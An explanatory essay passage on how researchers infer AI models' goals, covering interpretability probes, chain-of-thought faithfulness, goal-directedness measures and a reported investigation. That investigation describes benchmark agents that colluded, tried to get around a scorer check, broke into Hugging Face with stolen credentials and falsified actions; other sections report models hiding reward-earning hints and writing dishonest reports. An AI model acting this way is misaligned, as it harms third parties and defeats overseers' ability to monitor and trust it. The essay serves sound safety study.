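Gurnee and colleagues used a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each token, they calculated how a small change in the network's activity at a given depth affects the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gives each token a list of weights, and multiplying these by the network's activity gives a score, as with a linear probe. But the weights come from the model's own connections, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance which state to look for. The highest-scoring tokens are roughly the ones the model is ready to produce if an occasion arises.

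These tokens often name the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scores highly although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

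The representation of "spider" might have worked only because it already contained a trace of the number 8. To check this, the researchers also replaced the answer directly and compared the effects. Replacing the animal had its effect at an earlier stage of processing, so the model had represented the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

But routine tasks often don't depend on these representations. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When they asked Claude to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" scored highly in both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on its representation.

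In another experiment, Claude continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared among the high-scoring tokens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear and Claude answered 46. Replacing every number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where Claude broke its lines.

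By Cummins's standard, Claude acquires a belief about a line's length when someone asks about it, because it can then reason from the length. When Claude is only continuing the text, it uses information about length to place line breaks, but that information is apparently not in a form it can reason with. A model can therefore follow a rule routinely and still work out the corresponding fact when it needs to, as a person may do with a habit.

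This limits what the method can reveal about a model's goals. In one model trained to write malicious code, the high-scoring tokens included "secretly" and "trick", and Gurnee and colleagues thought such readings could help people monitor models. But they warned that training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it became as automatic as breaking lines, and then it might not appear among the tokens. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and some of its readings make no sense to people.

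### Reasons a model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text accurately describes how the model reaches its answer, a reader can find the model's subgoals in it as easily as they can read the conditions of a rule in Soar. But Claude's account of how it adds numbers shows why readers need to check that the description is accurate.

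Researchers can give a model a reason to choose an answer and then look for that reason in its explanation. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models biased towards wrong answers often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Maar and colleagues quote this study and took the finding as a sign of planning. To write an argument that leads to the suggested answer, a model must already represent that answer, so the answer can work like a rhyme word that the earlier text prepares for.

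Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length. They put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right, and compared the model's answers with and without the hint. If the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed why most of these answers changed.

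Researchers trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer almost every time, but in five of the six settings their written reasoning mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of cases.

A good reply to this evidence is that the experiments use a task that doesn't require written reasoning, since a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. When a problem is too long to solve silently, the model has to use the text as working memory. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this when they suppressed the internal representations that their lens identifies. Claude's performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer directly. The model was apparently using the written steps for part of the computation, so reading them would reveal part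 of how it reached its answer.

What a model is ready to say about its conduct can also influence that conduct. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations. They trained only these reflections. In the test, Claude wrote progress reports on 27 searches for software bugs in which an agent had found no bugs and had inserted one into the code. Nobody asked Claude to reflect. A second model graded the reports for dishonesty on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 afterwards. Suppressing the representations of words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it back to 0.22.

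This shows that developers can make stated principles cause behaviour, but not that the reasons models ordinarily give do so. Still, reading a model's reasoning can uncover plans that its actions don't make obvious, and Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have caught models pursuing hidden goals this way. Reading the reasoning will uncover less if models learn to do more of their planning without writing it down. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning it had become harder to find out what its models were doing by reading their reasoning.

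### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

Investigators had to rely heavily on written reasoning after a real attack in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the agents found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They may have been looking for solutions to their tasks or for something else that Hugging Face's servers might contain.

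METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR evaluates the abilities and behaviour of AI models. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning.

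The inference also rested on evidence besides what the agents wrote about their motives. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they had little need for anyone else's solutions. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, and the developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken in the intended way. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by other means. Before the attack, most activity on the board was about getting around this check. The agents hoped to learn how it worked from records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face.

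On this account, the attack was a subgoal of a subgoal. The agents wanted access to Hugging Face to understand the scorer, and they wanted to understand the scorer to get a passing score. They believed OpenAI had implemented the check, but it had not, and the generated flags would have been enough. An experimenter could test METR's conclusion in a safe simulation by letting agents learn that the scorer checks only the flag. If they want only a passing score, they should submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone.

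Some might not stop, because a wish for a passing score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for others. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they thought the research would be widely useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. An agent might therefore have accepted requests out of trained habit and added a reason for doing so. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so their findings don't show how far this was true.

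METR was fairly confident in the records. It traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and estimated from this that its transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but all the cases the investigators found were small experiments. The agents showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

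METR was less confident in its reading of the records, because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5 per cent of the attackers. These analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysts were lying but could not rule it out. An analyst that shares an agent's point of view may well accept the agent's stated reason and overlook a habit behind it.

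### Inferring goals from behaviour alone

A model's choices also provide evidence about its goals, and people can use this evidence without reading the model's reasoning or looking inside it. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, asked how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For one choice among *n* actions, their measure comes to

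G = max over β of E[log₂ *p*ᵦ(*a*) + log₂ *n*]

Here *p*ᵦ(*a*) is the probability that an imaginary agent with the goal would choose action *a*, and β sets how strongly that agent favours the better actions. E means an average over the actions that the real system takes. Suppose that a mouse repeatedly chooses between two tunnels, one of which contains cheese. If it picks the right tunnel every time, G is 1 bit. If it does so 80 per cent of the time, the best imaginary agent also does so 80 per cent of the time, and

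G = 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 ≈ 0.28

If it picks the right tunnel half the time, G is 0, because assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict its choices. When nobody knows the goal, researchers can try many possible goals and look for the one that best predicts the choices.

The number depends on the situations in which researchers observe the system. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, the goals of getting the coin and of reaching the end would score almost the same.

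*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully language models use their abilities to achieve a goal they are given. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well a model performed each part of a task separately, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan. From this they calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities. For example, if a model would score 20 points by choosing at random and 80 by fully using its abilities, an actual score of 65 means it has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over random choice.

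Most of the models tested did not make full use of their abilities, and encouraging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. Measuring how fully a model uses its abilities separates a lack of effort from a lack of ability, which a simple test score doesn't do. But a low result doesn't show whether the model is pursuing another goal or stopping early by habit, and a high result may come from a heuristic that happens to suit the task.

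### A rule that nobody has written down

Suppose that a travel assistant based on a language model always recommends the first hotel in a list. Its users ask for the cheapest room, and the lists they give it run from the cheapest hotel to the most expensive. The assistant was never told to choose the first hotel, and it never mentions this rule. Each kind of evidence could suggest that it compares prices:

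| Evidence | What people would probably find | What would reveal the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | The model represents the prices | Changing the represented prices does not change its choice |
| Written reasoning | The model explains that the hotel is the cheapest | Changing the prices in its reasoning does not change its choice |
| Behaviour | The model recommends the cheapest hotel every time | Shuffling the list makes it recommend more expensive hotels |

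The representation of the prices may have no effect on the recommendations, just as the representation of "Spanish" had no effect on how Claude continued the Spanish passage. The explanation may come from what people usually write about choosing hotels, like Claude's explanation of how it added numbers. And the recommendations would get a perfect score on a measure of how well the goal of saving money predicts them.

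Shuffling the list is the easiest test because it needs no access to the model's activity or reasoning. But if the assistant still recommends the first hotel, that would not prove it is following a heuristic. Its goal might be to promote a hotel chain that happens to come first in the shuffled lists. A tester could check by putting that chain third. An assistant that follows list order would still recommend the first hotel, while one that favours the chain would recommend the third.
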